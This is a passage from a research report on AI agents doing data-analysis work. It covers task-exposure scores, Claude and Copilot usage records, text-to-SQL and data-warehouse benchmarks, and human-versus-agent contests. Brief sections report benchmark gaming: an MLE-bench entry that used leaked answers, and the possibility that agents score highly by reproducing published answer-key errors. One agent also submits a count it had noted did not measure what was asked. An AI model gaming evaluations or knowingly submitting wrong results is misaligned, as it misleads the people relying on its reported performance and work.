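The instructions also described a model that could take in only 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) repeated the assessment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet so that scores could change as models improved. Those models are now old too. Since companies can buy agents that run code and search internal data, the upper 2023 score is probably the best guide to what is feasible today.

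### Records of what people ask for

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations that Americans had with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between January and September 2024. A language model matched the user's goal and the chatbot's actions in each conversation separately to O*NET's work activities, which are broader than tasks and common to many occupations. If someone asks how to merge two spreadsheets, for example, the user's goal is to process data, while the chatbot is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activities in common.

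Each occupation then received a score between 0 and 1, based on how often its activities came up, how often the chatbot completed them and how much of each activity it could handle. Data scientists scored 0.36, and market research analysts and management analysts 0.35 each. All three were near the top, since the highest score was 0.49, for interpreters and translators. The score isn't the share of a job's tasks that Copilot could do. Data scientists score high partly because they gather information and explain things, which students and shoppers also ask a chatbot to do.

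Anthropic's Economic Index uses narrower categories. For the first report, in February 2025, Anthropic had Claude match each of about a million conversations to the closest O*NET task. Computer and mathematical occupations, which include data scientists, employ only about 3% of American workers, but their tasks accounted for 37.2% of the conversations. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and use was still concentrated in coding.

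These records show the task but not the user's occupation. If a marketing manager asks Claude why northern sales fell, the conversation counts towards data analysis just as an analyst's request would. The manager may be using Claude instead of an analyst, while the analyst may be using it to help with their own work, but both conversations raise the measured exposure of data scientists. A student's statistics homework can also raise it, unless the researchers filter out conversations that aren't about work.

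The figures also depend on who each AI company's customers are. Claude is popular with programmers, so its records contain a lot of code, which explains some of the measured exposure of data scientists. Analysts who use an agent built into their data warehouse might not appear in either company's records.

### The official task list

O*NET lists 16 tasks for data scientists. The labels in the table's middle column come from applying the wording of Eloundou and colleagues' instructions to each task, so they are not the raters' own. The last column relies on published summaries, which usually describe activities broader than a single task.

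| Data scientists' tasks, shortened | Exposure under the 2023 instructions | Records of use |
|---|---|---|
| Write functions or applications for analyses | Direct | High: coding is the main work use of Claude |
| Clean raw data; create charts | Direct, by writing code | High, as part of data analysis |
| Select features (the columns a model uses); compare models | Direct, by writing code | Probably high, as coding |
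| Design surveys; choose samples | Direct | Not singled out |
| Present results to managers | Direct for writing, none for speaking | High for writing |
| Propose solutions in engineering and science | Direct | Not singled out |
| Process large datasets; identify relationships and trends | With software | High: a third of researchers' Claude sessions are data analysis |
| Test and reformulate models | With software | Probably high, as coding |
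| Read research to find new techniques | With software | High: gathering information is a leading use of Copilot |
| Identify business problems; identify solutions to them | With software | Not singled out |
| Recommend solutions to stakeholders | None, if done in person | Not singled out |

If presenting results counts as directly exposed, nine of the 16 tasks are directly exposed, six are exposed with software and one is not exposed. The lower, middle and upper scores are then 56%, 75% and 94%. For occupations that need about as much preparation, human raters' scores averaged 23%, 47% and 71%.

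The instructions could also be read to mean that cleaning data, selecting features and comparing models require access to the data, which a chatbot alone didn't have. Relabeling those three tasks would cut the lower score to 38% and leave the upper one at 94%. Some of the labels are also generous. The instructions label a computer scientist's task of applying theoretical expertise to create new technology as directly exposed, on the grounds that a model can learn the theory. Proposing solutions in engineering is labeled the same way for the same reason, though few engineers would say that a chatbot halves the time it takes to propose a good one.

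The O*NET list has no entry for several things the analyst did in the Duluth case: deciding which of two sales tables to trust, phoning a shop, comparing a total with the finance department's accounts, and answering an insurer's objections. If O*NET added those four tasks and raters found no exposure in any of them, the upper score would fall from 94% to 75%. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a task list may omit work needed to do a job competently. For analysts, the omitted work is largely domain judgement, so scores based on the list probably overstate how much of the job AI can speed up.

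### The gap between feasible and observed use

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined the ratings with Anthropic's usage records into a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if the 2023 ratings classify it as feasible and there is enough work-related use of Claude for it. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. The measure averages the tasks, weighting each by its share of working time.

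Suppose an analyst spends 40% of the week on queries and cleaning, 20% on charts and reports, and 40% on work with no recorded Claude use. If people fully automate the queries and cleaning with Claude but work alongside it on the charts and reports, observed exposure is 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%. AI may still do less than half of this analyst's work, because a task counts once it appears in enough conversations, even if most analysts still do it by hand.

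In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated feasible for AI, but Claude covered only 33%. According to Euronews (2026), observed exposure in business and finance, which includes financial, management and market research analysts, is about 30% of what is feasible.

Individual occupations differ widely from these averages. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Market research analysts and marketing specialists, who are counted as one category, are at about 65%. That figure is hard to interpret because the category combines people who study customers with people who write advertising, and Claude's users do a lot of writing. Financial analysts are also among the ten most exposed occupations. Data scientists are not, and the article gives no figure for them.

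Massenkoff and McCrory suggest several reasons for the gap, including the limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software and the time people spend checking the output. The need for software applies to analysts' work, since an agent can't query a data warehouse until somebody connects it. Part of the gap also comes from the measure itself, which includes only Claude and relies on data from the second half of 2025. Use has surely spread since.

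Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections. The relationship was slight, with projected ten-year growth 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, and the 2023 ratings alone showed no relationship. Data scientists are an exception, with high ratings and some of the fastest projected growth of any occupation. Because the projections are forecasts, this comparison can't show what AI has done to jobs. Studies of vacancies and employment test that more directly.

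### Delegating and working together

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little discussion, or mainly passes error messages back until the code works. It counts as augmentation if the user refines the work with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check a draft.

On Claude.ai, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% automation in the first report, and augmentation was still just over half in the January 2026 edition. Automation is more common when businesses connect Claude to their own software through the API, an interface for programs. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 classed 77% of that use as automation. Data work that runs every night without anyone typing a question would belong in this category.

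Automation in this sense is different from substitution. If the analyst in the homeware example pastes in the table descriptions, asks for a query, gets one and ends the conversation there, it counts as automation. The record omits the analyst's later work of adding the missing `is_current` condition and comparing the total with the accounts. An hour-long argument with Claude would count as augmentation, even if the user then cancelled a contract with a consultant. The API figures have a similar problem, because an automated request may replace an analyst's work or produce a report that nobody would have paid an analyst to write.

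In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that what people get from a session depends heavily on which product they use. Chat, for example, provides more explanations than Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An analyst who switched from one to the other could therefore change the statistics even if the job stayed the same.

Usage records also don't show whether the answer was right. For the January 2026 edition, Claude estimated from each conversation whether the task had succeeded, and Anthropic reports how the success rate changes as tasks get more complex. But a sales total that counts some orders twice looks like a success to anyone who reads only the conversation. The 2023 ratings don't address this problem either, since the raters only judged whether a model could maintain quality. Benchmarks with known answers avoid it.

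### From exposure to hours

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, calls exposure scores "conjecture" and warns against using them to isolate AI's effect on the labour market. Eloundou and colleagues say their scores don't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that most measures leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether companies adopt the technology. Even apart from these objections about what companies do with AI, it is difficult to convert a share of tasks into a share of hours.

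O*NET is still collecting data on data scientists, and its list of their 16 tasks has no ratings of how often they do each one. The tasks are unlikely to take equal time. Cleaning data and designing surveys each count as one task, but many data scientists clean data every week and never design a survey.

Anthropic has roughly compared time and AI use for scientific researchers, who also analyse data. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, published in November 2026, data analysis made up 33.7% of the 207,049 sessions Anthropic examined and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Both shares exceed the 27.6% of their time that Anthropic estimated researchers spend on it. Scientists in an accompanying survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above analysis in importance for results. Session counts don't show how much time Claude saved,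 since one session may replace a day's work and another may only fix a chart label.

The 2023 ratings imply a minimum time saving under the strong assumptions that the 16 tasks take equal time, the labels in the table are right and companies use AI wherever it is feasible. An exposed task takes at most half as long as before, so if 94% of the work is exposed, total time falls by at least 47%. If only direct exposure counts, it falls by at least 28%. The definition of exposure covers all the time a worker needs to reach the same quality, including checking, so these figures correspond to s − v in the formula for analyst hours.

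A team that used to work 100 hours a month would work 73 hours after a 47% saving if demand elasticity is 0.5, and 137 hours if it is 1.5. With the 28% saving, it would work 85 and 118 hours, respectively. Demand elasticity determines whether hours rise or fall, and the exposure score affects how much they change.

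## Benchmarks of AI agents working alone on data tasks

Unlike exposure scores, benchmarks measure whether an agent's answers are right. Researchers give an agent a database and a question, let it work without help, and compare the result with an answer key. The best score on one well-known test of query writing is now close to 100%, but the best agent completes about a third of the tasks on a test that more closely resembles a company's work.

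### Writing queries

In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a program runs the agent's query and a human annotator's query, and marks the agent's correct if both return the same result.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is harder than earlier benchmarks because it uses databases like those that companies keep. The paper's own agent solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider benchmark and 73.0% on BIRD, another widely used one. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a set of 547 questions for the Snowflake data warehouse, the best result rose from 23.8% at release to 96.7% in September 2026, according to *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026). The best result on BIRD was 82.4%, below the 93.0% that BIRD lists for a group of data engineers and database students.

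Many of the answer keys behind these scores were wrong. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues had an AI agent examine each question by running test queries, then reviewed every error it reported. They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public answers (62.8%).

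In both BIRD and Spider, the most common cause of annotation errors was that the annotator had misunderstood the data or how the tables were organised. Some Spider queries joined tables in a way that repeated rows, as when an order is counted twice because its shop changed managers. Other errors came from gaps in the annotators' domain knowledge. One BIRD question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the annotator used a column that also included kindergarten. In questions about Formula 1, annotators left out drivers who finished a lap behind the leader. About a quarter of the faulty Spider questions were ambiguous. Seven of them, for example, required the agent to remove quotation marks from the output but did not tell it to.

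An error in the answer key can cost an agent a point for a correct answer or give it one for repeating the annotator's mistake. To measure the overall effect, Jin and colleagues took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors, and retested 16 agents. On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so the average agent gained about eight points. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while another fell from second place to eleventh. The new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one.

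Jin and colleagues didn't rescore any agents on Spider, so the 96.7% score is harder to interpret. They used the answer keys from August 2025, and the benchmark's makers updated those keys that October. XLANG Lab, which runs the leaderboard, notes that results change as it revises the examples. The score may be roughly right if most of the errors in the keys are gone. If many remain, an agent could reach 96.7% only by reproducing them, perhaps because its makers had studied the published answers. About half of the 547 questions had public answer queries by August 2026.

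The questions are also simpler than the size of the databases suggests. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that 80% of the tables in Spider 2.0-Snow have the same columns as another table, often because one log is split into a table for each day. Three quarters of the questions with public answers need at most two distinct tables. An agent with a very high score can therefore probably write the query once it knows what to ask for, but its score is weak evidence of whether it can find the right records among hundreds of unfamiliar tables.

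The audit also suggests that people often make mistakes on these tasks. Two annotators worked on each BIRD question independently and an expert reviewed the result, yet about half of the questions in the audited subset still contained an error. Analysts who know their own company's tables would presumably do better than annotators covering 37 subject areas. Still, treating the human answer as correct by definition will overstate how far agents fall short of people.

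### Messier data and linked questions

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark, which is based on difficulties described in interviews with six companies that were building data agents. The benchmark has 104 questions over 17 datasets. Each question needs data from at least two databases, and the databases run on four different systems. Because public data is usually clean, the researchers made it messier. For example, a book might be `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in another, and a contract worth $1.5 million might appear as "1.5M" in one row and in words in the next.

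Each agent tried every question five times. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 57% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. The best agent got at least one right answer on only 70% of the questions. No agent solved any of the three questions about patents, where the dates are embedded in text and written in many forms.

Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failures by cause. Among runs that finished with a wrong answer, 57% had the right plan but faulty code, 31% had a plan that could not have worked, and 11% used the wrong data. A second model attributed 44% of these failures to faulty code and 42% to faulty plans, so the split between the two causes is uncertain, but together they accounted for almost nine in ten failures in both classifications.

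One faulty plan averaged the average ratings of books instead of the individual ratings. If one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 three-star reviews, this method gives 4.0, but the average review is 3.02. A typical coding mistake was a text search for "MALE" that also matched "FEMALE" and so recorded the wrong sex for patients. An analyst who looked at a few rows of the output would probably catch the second mistake but might miss the first, because it gives a believable number.

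Some agents also received notes about how the data was damaged. The notes changed accuracy by no more than four points in either direction. They covered whole datasets, and agents sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one by correcting for a problem that didn't affect the question. In this test, agents had more trouble writing code that could read all the dates than recognizing that the dates were messy.

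The benchmark leaves out open-ended questions because they have no single stable answer to grade against. Ma and colleagues give the example "why are my sales going down?", which is almost exactly what the sales director asked about the northern region.

Real analyses also build on each other, so *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a whole set of questions at once. Its 58 questions cover three invented companies: a clothing brand, a travel agency and a software firm. Three AI models grade each answer, and the median grade counts. The best combination of model and software earned 82% of the available points. It earned 97% on the clothing brand, where the evidence was in customer reviews, and 70% on the travel agency, where agents had to look at advertising images.

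In the travel task, polished photographs get more clicks than casual ones partly because the fictional agency used them more often for popular subjects such as festivals. Comparing images of the same subject cuts the difference from 8.35% to 3.88%, but an agent has to classify the images by subject first. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a list of twelve labels after looking at a single image, then forced all the other images into them. The list missed some subjects, and four later answers about audiences, budgets and creative strategy failed as a result.

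Such chains accounted for 42% of all the points that agents lost, and each original mistake led to about two more wrong answers. For a person checking an agent's report, an error in the customer groups on page one therefore matters more than an error in a single chart, and several answers that agree may all rest on the same mistake.

Misreading the question accounted for even more of the lost points, 51.5%. One agent correctly found that a clothing defect peaked from June to September, but when asked about the peak, it compared sales for April to September. It used the right months in its other two attempts.

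### A simulated delivery company

Argo-Bench comes closest to an analyst's job, because it grades what an agent does with its findings. Tomitsuka and colleagues simulated a food delivery platform in New York City in 2024, with 81 million orders, and stored its business records in a data warehouse of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The tables follow the format of Oracle E-Business Suite, software that large companies use for accounting, payroll and orders. The simulated costs and fees per delivery are within 5% of the city's published figures in 13 of 16 quarterly comparisons.

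A simulator can identify every fraud and show what would have happened after a different decision, which a real company's records can't do. The agent sees only the data warehouse. It explores the tables with SQL and Python, then submits its work through a program that imitates the company's internal tools. It might ban accounts, forecast costs, divide a budget or publish the table behind a dashboard. The grader scores a list of bans, for example, by the fraud losses they prevent, minus the profit lost from honest customers and the cost of reviewing each case.

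One of the 210 tasks concerns the city's minimum pay for couriers, which rose from $17.96 to $19.56 an hour on April 1, 2024. The minimum applies to all the time couriers spend online, and the platform tops up their pay in any week when it falls below the minimum. In April the top-ups and related adjustments came to $1.44 million. The task is to work out May's total, given that the platform has restricted when couriers can go online and now expects 2.31 million hours.

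One task asks an agent to forecast the difference between couriers' minimum pay and their delivery earnings in May. The true figure was $33,266, and an agent that assumes May will look like April misses it by $1.41 million. To do better, the agent has to calculate that the minimum for 2.31 million hours is about $45 million, estimate delivery earnings from April's normal weeks, and subtract them from the minimum. The researchers' own solution scored 94 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72. Twelve of the 14 models did worse than a forecast that repeated April with a wide margin of error.

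The table shows six of the 14 models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested. A task counts as solved if the model scores at least 95 out of 100 on it. The last row shows the combined fees for using the model and searching the warehouse.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 34.8% | 28.6% | 27.6% | 24.8% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
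| Mean score | 59.5 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 49.5 | 28.4 | 15.0 |
| Finance | 90.0 | 75.6 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 56.1 |
| Compliance | 81.6 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 42.9 |
| Dashboards | 84.6 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 63.4 | 18.8 | 10.1 |
| Fraud | 66.1 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 33.6 | 19.1 |
| Forecasting | 35.3 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 15.8 | 2.1 |
| Cost per task | $5.53 | $4.42 | $3.32 | $1.09 | $5.35 | $0.70 |

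The best models do well on finance and compliance, where the books usually determine the answer, but none scores as high as 40 on forecasting. Each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's 34.8% is 27% to 43%.

These scores are probably already out of date, since new versions have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 17.3 and its successor 51.8, while GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-6 Sol by about 13 points at a lower price. Tomitsuka and colleagues tested models available in September 2026 and left out the more expensive Claude Fable 5.

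At $5.53, a task costs less than six minutes of a median American data scientist's pay. The time people spend on the results matters much more than this fee. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that take a person four hours each. An agent solves 35 of them, a person spends an hour checking each of the 100 results, and the team redoes the other 65 tasks from scratch. Checking takes 100 hours and rework takes 260, so the team spends 360 hours instead of 400, a saving of only 10%. In the formula for analyst hours, s is 0.35 and v is 0.25. If the agent solved 70 of the tasks, the total would fall to 220 hours, a saving of 45%.

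The example is too pessimistic in counting every unsolved task as worthless, since Opus's mean score of 59.5 shows that many of its attempts were partly right. It also assumes, too optimistically, that an hour of checking always reveals a failure, and the mistakes agents made in Argo-Bench show why it might not.

### How the agents failed

Many of the failing runs used sound statistical methods, but Tomitsuka and colleagues found that the agents in those runs had read the wrong record, pursued the wrong objective or measured the wrong quantity.

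One example of a wrong record comes from a marketing dashboard task, which asks whether discount offers paid off, separately for members and non-members of the platform's subscription scheme. When a member's card is declined, the benefits continue for seven days and then stop, but the contract stays on the books until the platform cancels it about two weeks later. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran the 14 models at up to four levels of reasoning effort, for 47 settings in all. In 24 of the failing runs, the model used the contract dates to decide who was a member. In the only three runs that published the right table, the model rebuilt each customer's membership from the billing history and compared the result with the orders that had received a member's discount.

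GPT-6.1 Sol also began with the contract dates, but it started again after finding 1,057 orders that its rule attributed to members even though they had received no benefit. Claude Sonnet 5.5, run at a lower effort setting than its best one, found a similar conflict with a similar check but settled on a rule that still conflicted with 1,247 orders.

A manager might not have noticed the more common of the milder errors, which typically made the count behind a member figure wrong by 1.1%. But one count was off by 27%, and one offer was wrongly shown as losing money instead of making it, or the reverse. The grader gives zero to any dashboard with a wrong row, which is stricter than most companies would be. Across all the dashboard tasks, two thirds of the tables with the correct columns and format still scored zero because of their values.

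The courier-bonus task shows how an agent can pursue the wrong objective. The platform spends $24.0 million a year on courier bonuses and wants to cut $9.6 million. It pays these bonuses to avoid surge pay, the extra money it has to offer when too few couriers are working. Removing a bonus saves its cost but increases surge pay, so the best plan removes the bonuses that prevent the least surge pay.

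GPT-6 Astra found places and hours where the platform had randomly withheld bonuses. It used these as an experiment to estimate how many courier-hours each bonus dollar bought, then cut the bonuses that bought the fewest. A hypothetical example shows how this method can cut the wrong bonuses. Suppose a $100 bonus in a quiet district adds ten courier-hours but prevents only $20 of surge pay, because enough couriers were already working. In a busy district, the same bonus adds four courier-hours and prevents $150 of surge pay. If the platform compared courier-hours, it would cut the busy district's bonus and lose a net $50. If it compared surge pay prevented, it would cut the quiet district's bonus and save a net $80.

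In the simulation, cutting every bonus by the same proportion would have saved the platform $402,037 after the extra surge pay. Astra's plan lost $86,281. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out that bonuses replace surge pay and saved $3.09 million, close to the maximum of $3.12 million. The grader gives zero for doing no better than the equal cut and 100 for the maximum, so Opus scored:

```
100 × (3.09 − 0.40) / (3.12 − 0.40) = 99
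```

Astra scored zero, although its plan met the budget and its statistics were careful. A reviewer who checked only the calculations could easily have approved it.

Tomitsuka and colleagues also ran a version of the task in which they told agents what the bonuses were for and that the platform had withheld some at random. The mean score across all 47 settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7, and Astra's rose from zero to 74.9. Agents got both hints at once, so the separate effects are unknown. Knowing why the company pays a bonus is domain judgement, and here a few sentences conveyed much of it. The Data Agent Benchmark's notes helped much less, perhaps because they described messy data that agents still had to write code to clean, whereas these hints changed what the agents tried to achieve.

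A manager's mistaken advice can do as much harm as missing information. In another task, agents had to find couriers who were stealing orders. A longer version of the prompt explained the scheme and recommended learning from the couriers whom the platform's risk software had already flagged. But among the couriers it had warned but not dismissed, the software had missed more than half of the thieves, so agents that trained a model on its decisions also overlooked thieves. At one effort setting, Astra caught none of the 78 thieves with the longer prompt and 40 with the shorter one. The average score across all settings was 8.8 with the longer prompt and 32.0 with the shorter one.

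The wrong-quantity failures often came from differences of definition. One task asks how many location reports the couriers' app sent each month. The app sends a report every half hour while a courier waits for work, but the data warehouse keeps only one an hour. Of the 47 runs, 46 got every month wrong, and 29 of them gave the same figure for January, 13,575,751 instead of 14,541,453. Astra wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. If a company had used one agent to check another on this task, the two agents would often have agreed on the wrong number, a risk that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

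Another task was to find orders that the platform turned away because restaurant kitchens were full. No run got it right. When the researchers explained that they meant refusals by the platform, not by the restaurant after it received the order, 18 of the 47 runs succeeded. They acknowledge that the original question was unclear. An analyst might have made the same mistake, but could also have asked what the question meant.

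The agents were also too confident in their forecasts. Each forecast came with a range that was supposed to contain the true value 80% of the time, but across 4,553 forecasts the ranges contained it only 44.8% of the time. One reason was that the agents had data only from 2024, so they couldn't learn from earlier years how much orders rise in December. But coverage was about as low for the other months. In those months, a simple rule that used the latest value and a range based on past changes covered the true value 66% of the time. A company that budgeted for the top of an agent's range would run out of money more often than it expected.

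### Clean tables and nobody to ask

Some features of Argo-Bench make the work easier than it would be at a company. Its warehouse has no abandoned tables or conflicting figures, so an agent can't make the `sales_daily` mistake. Three consultants with 14 to 31 years of experience advised on the design and called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Tomitsuka and colleagues left these problems out because, if two tables conflicted, the right answer would depend on unwritten conventions. They also ensured that the warehouse alone contains enough information to solve every task.

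Other features make Argo-Bench harder. Companies make up for messy tables with semantic layers and colleagues who know the history, and the agents had neither. Every task also started with an empty file system, so an agent that worked out the membership rules in one task couldn't use them in the next, whereas a new employee would learn the warehouse over the first few weeks. *BIRD-INTERACT*, a text-to-SQL benchmark with 600 tasks, has a setting in which the agent can choose to ask a simulated user about an ambiguous request. A similar option in Argo-Bench would probably have helped with the kitchen question, if the agents had recognised that they needed to ask.

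These effects work in opposite directions, and no test has measured which is larger. Tomitsuka and colleagues say that Argo-Bench compares agents and doesn't estimate how well they would perform on a real company's warehouse.

They also have a commercial interest, since they work for TextQL, which sells data agents and benefits if customers believe that a general-purpose model isn't enough by itself. TextQL has released a version of the warehouse, the tasks and the basic agent it used, but not the simulator or the graders, so outsiders can repeat the runs but depend on TextQL to score them. Commercial ties are common in this research. Most of the people behind AvalancheBench work for Snowflake and tested agents with Snowflake's software, and four of the Data Agent Benchmark's eleven authors work for Hasura PromptQL, which also sells software for asking questions about company data.

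The test also has no human baseline. Tomitsuka and colleagues wrote a solution to every task to prove it was solvable, but they had designed the company they were analysing. On a task about couriers and customers who conspired to claim refunds, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored slightly higher than the researchers' own solution. An experienced data scientist who had never seen the warehouse, had no documentation and couldn't ask anyone might solve more than a third of the tasks in a working day, or far fewer. Contests such as AgentDS compare human teams with AI agents directly by giving them the same problems.

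## Contests between AI agents and human teams on problems that need domain knowledge

AgentDS is a contest that researchers at the University of Minnesota ran over ten days in October 2025. It had 17 prediction problems from six industries: commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. The problems included predicting which patients would return to hospital, how long a food would keep and which insurance claims were fraudulent. Twenty-nine teams, with 80 members in total, submitted predictions and could use any AI tools they wanted. Luo, Du and colleagues then had eight AI systems attempt the same problems without human help and calculated where each would have ranked (*AgentDS Technical Report*, 2026).

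The organisers generated the data and designed it so that standard methods would do badly. Each problem has a main table, but some of the information that determines the answer appears only in photographs, documents or linked files. In an earlier insurance dataset by the same group, some of this information appeared only in pictures of roofs. The organisers checked that a popular modelling method did worse using the main table alone.

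### A score based on rank

The problems have different measures of accuracy, so AgentDS converts each result into a rank. If n competitors enter a problem, each one scores:

```
(n + 1 − rank) / n
```

Second place among 15 entrants earns 14/15, or 0.93, and last place earns 0.07. A team that skips a problem gets zero. The overall score is found by averaging a team's problem scores within each industry and then averaging the six industry scores.

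The table shows the main results. Luo and colleagues ranked each AI entry separately against the 29 teams, so several AI entries can share a place.

| Entry | How it worked | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | People with any AI tools, ten days | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind | Agent, ten minutes per problem | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code | Agent, ten minutes per problem | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5 | One reply containing a program | 0.415 | 11th |
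| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reply containing a program | 0.391 | 11th |
| Julius AI | Agent, ten minutes per problem | 0.382 | 11th |
| GPT-4o | One reply containing a program | 0.183 | 14th |
| Median team | People with any AI tools, ten days | 0.156 | 15th |

The median is probably low because many teams skipped most of the problems. A team that won every healthcare problem and entered nothing else would score one sixth (0.167) and still finish above the median. If all 29 teams had entered every problem, their average would have been 0.52, almost the same as MorphMind's score. So MorphMind placed 9th largely because it attempted all 17 problems. It was about average among the teams that entered a given problem and far behind the best team.

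### What the people added

Luo and colleagues read the teams' code and reports to find out what the people had contributed. In the stronger teams, AI wrote most of the code and people decided what to try.

Some teams worked out what was wrong with a model before asking an agent to fix it. They noticed, for example, that forecasts were wrong at the peaks, or that the test data differed from the training data. Several teams had started with fully autonomous agents and given up on them, and one complained about the cost and the work of writing instructions.

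Teams also built domain knowledge into the data. In the healthcare problems, several compared patients' vital signs with the ranges that doctors consider normal. If the normal heart rate is 60 to 100 beats a minute, for example, patients at 50 and 110 are both 10 beats outside the range, while a patient at 80 is inside it. With a column that records these distances as 10, 10 and 0, the model doesn't have to learn from examples that both extremes matter. In other problems, teams added business rules such as thresholds for credit risk and for the number of recent credit inquiries.

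People rejected many of the agents' suggestions. Multiple teams reported that accepting AI-generated methods uncritically made their results worse. Agents often proposed complicated new columns that lowered the validation score, which measures how well a model predicts rows that the team held back from training.

Some competitors also distrusted good validation scores, because a team that tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the highest score is partly selecting for luck. Several picked a model with a slightly lower score because they expected it to do better on new data.

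These accounts come from the competitors, and nobody measured how much each decision improved the results. Normal heart rates are in any medical textbook, so the models almost certainly had that information, but the agents seem not to have applied it. James Sargsyan, who won the healthcare problems, was a master's student in computer science, according to the University of Minnesota's *MS Student James Sargsyan Earns Top Rankings in AgentDS Benchmark Competition* (2026). That suggests a competitor could do well without a clinical career by working out which medical facts were relevant and looking them up. Similarly, agents did much better on the courier-bonus task in Argo-Bench once the prompt explained what the bonuses were for.

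### How much AgentDS proves

Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI outperform either people or AI alone. The AgentDS contest can't show that people with AI beat people alone, because no teams had to work without AI. The organisers also didn't assign teams to different ways of working, so the best teams may have won because they had better data scientists.

The comparison with AI alone is also uneven. The agents had ten minutes per problem, or less than three hours for all 17, while teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. For the models that gave a single reply, Luo and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and provided only the file names of images and PDFs. Unsurprisingly, GPT-5.5 scored 0.04 on the problems with PDFs, while MorphMind, which could open the files, scored 0.59.

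The problems were designed to defeat standard methods, so agents using those methods were bound to do badly. This is reasonable to test, since real companies also keep important facts in notes and photographs. But the result is weak evidence of how often analysts face such problems.

Luo and colleagues disclose that two of them, Xun Xian and Jie Ding, are affiliated with AIScientists, which makes MorphMind. Ding, the paper's last author, is the company's co-founder and chief executive, according to MorphMind. The company sells AI research assistants that domain experts customise, so it benefits from both of the paper's main findings, that human expertise is essential and that MorphMind is the best of the tools. MorphMind's lead over Claude Code was only 0.05, which could easily depend on the choice of problems. The organisers have published the data and the results, so others can check them.

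An earlier version of the paper's abstract, which ChatPaper reproduces, put the AI-only entries "near or below the median". Luo and colleagues changed this to below the top quarter after testing models from spring 2026. Those models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with their successors. Today's agents would probably place higher than 9th, since one new version of Claude Sonnet tripled the average score on Argo-Bench.

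### Agents in Kaggle contests

Kaggle is a website where companies and researchers post prediction problems, often with prize money, and thousands of people compete to solve them. *MLE-bench*, which OpenAI released in 2024, uses 75 past Kaggle contests to compare agents with the people who entered them. An agent succeeds if its result would have earned at least a bronze medal, which means finishing in the top 10% of a contest with 1,000 or more teams, or the top 40% of one with fewer than 250.

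When OpenAI released *MLE-bench*, the best agent earned a medal in 16.9% of its contests. The highest score on the leaderboard is now 77.8%, from February 2026, but the agent's makers acknowledge that it used leaked answers. The best score without such a note is 61.3%, shared by two agents. One of them, MLEvolve, won medals in 80% of the simplest contests and 42% of the most complex. The newest entry on the leaderboard also dates from February, so current models could probably do better.

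Even the scores without that note need some caution. OpenAI lists known problems with 11 of the 75 contests, and in four of them the data reveals answers. In one, competitors predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, and a column names the person who sent the pizza. In three others, the best score is so close to the median that small differences decide the medals. Kaggle keeps its test data private, so OpenAI made new test sets from the training data. The agents and the people therefore didn't predict exactly the same rows.

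Agents may also have learned from people's published solutions. In *AutoMind*, Luo, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested the value of such material by giving an agent research papers and 3,237 forum posts in which Kaggle competitors explained what had worked, excluding posts about the contest it was attempting. On average the agent beat 41% of the human competitors, compared with 33% without this material. Agents can therefore use some of what experienced data scientists know once it is written down.

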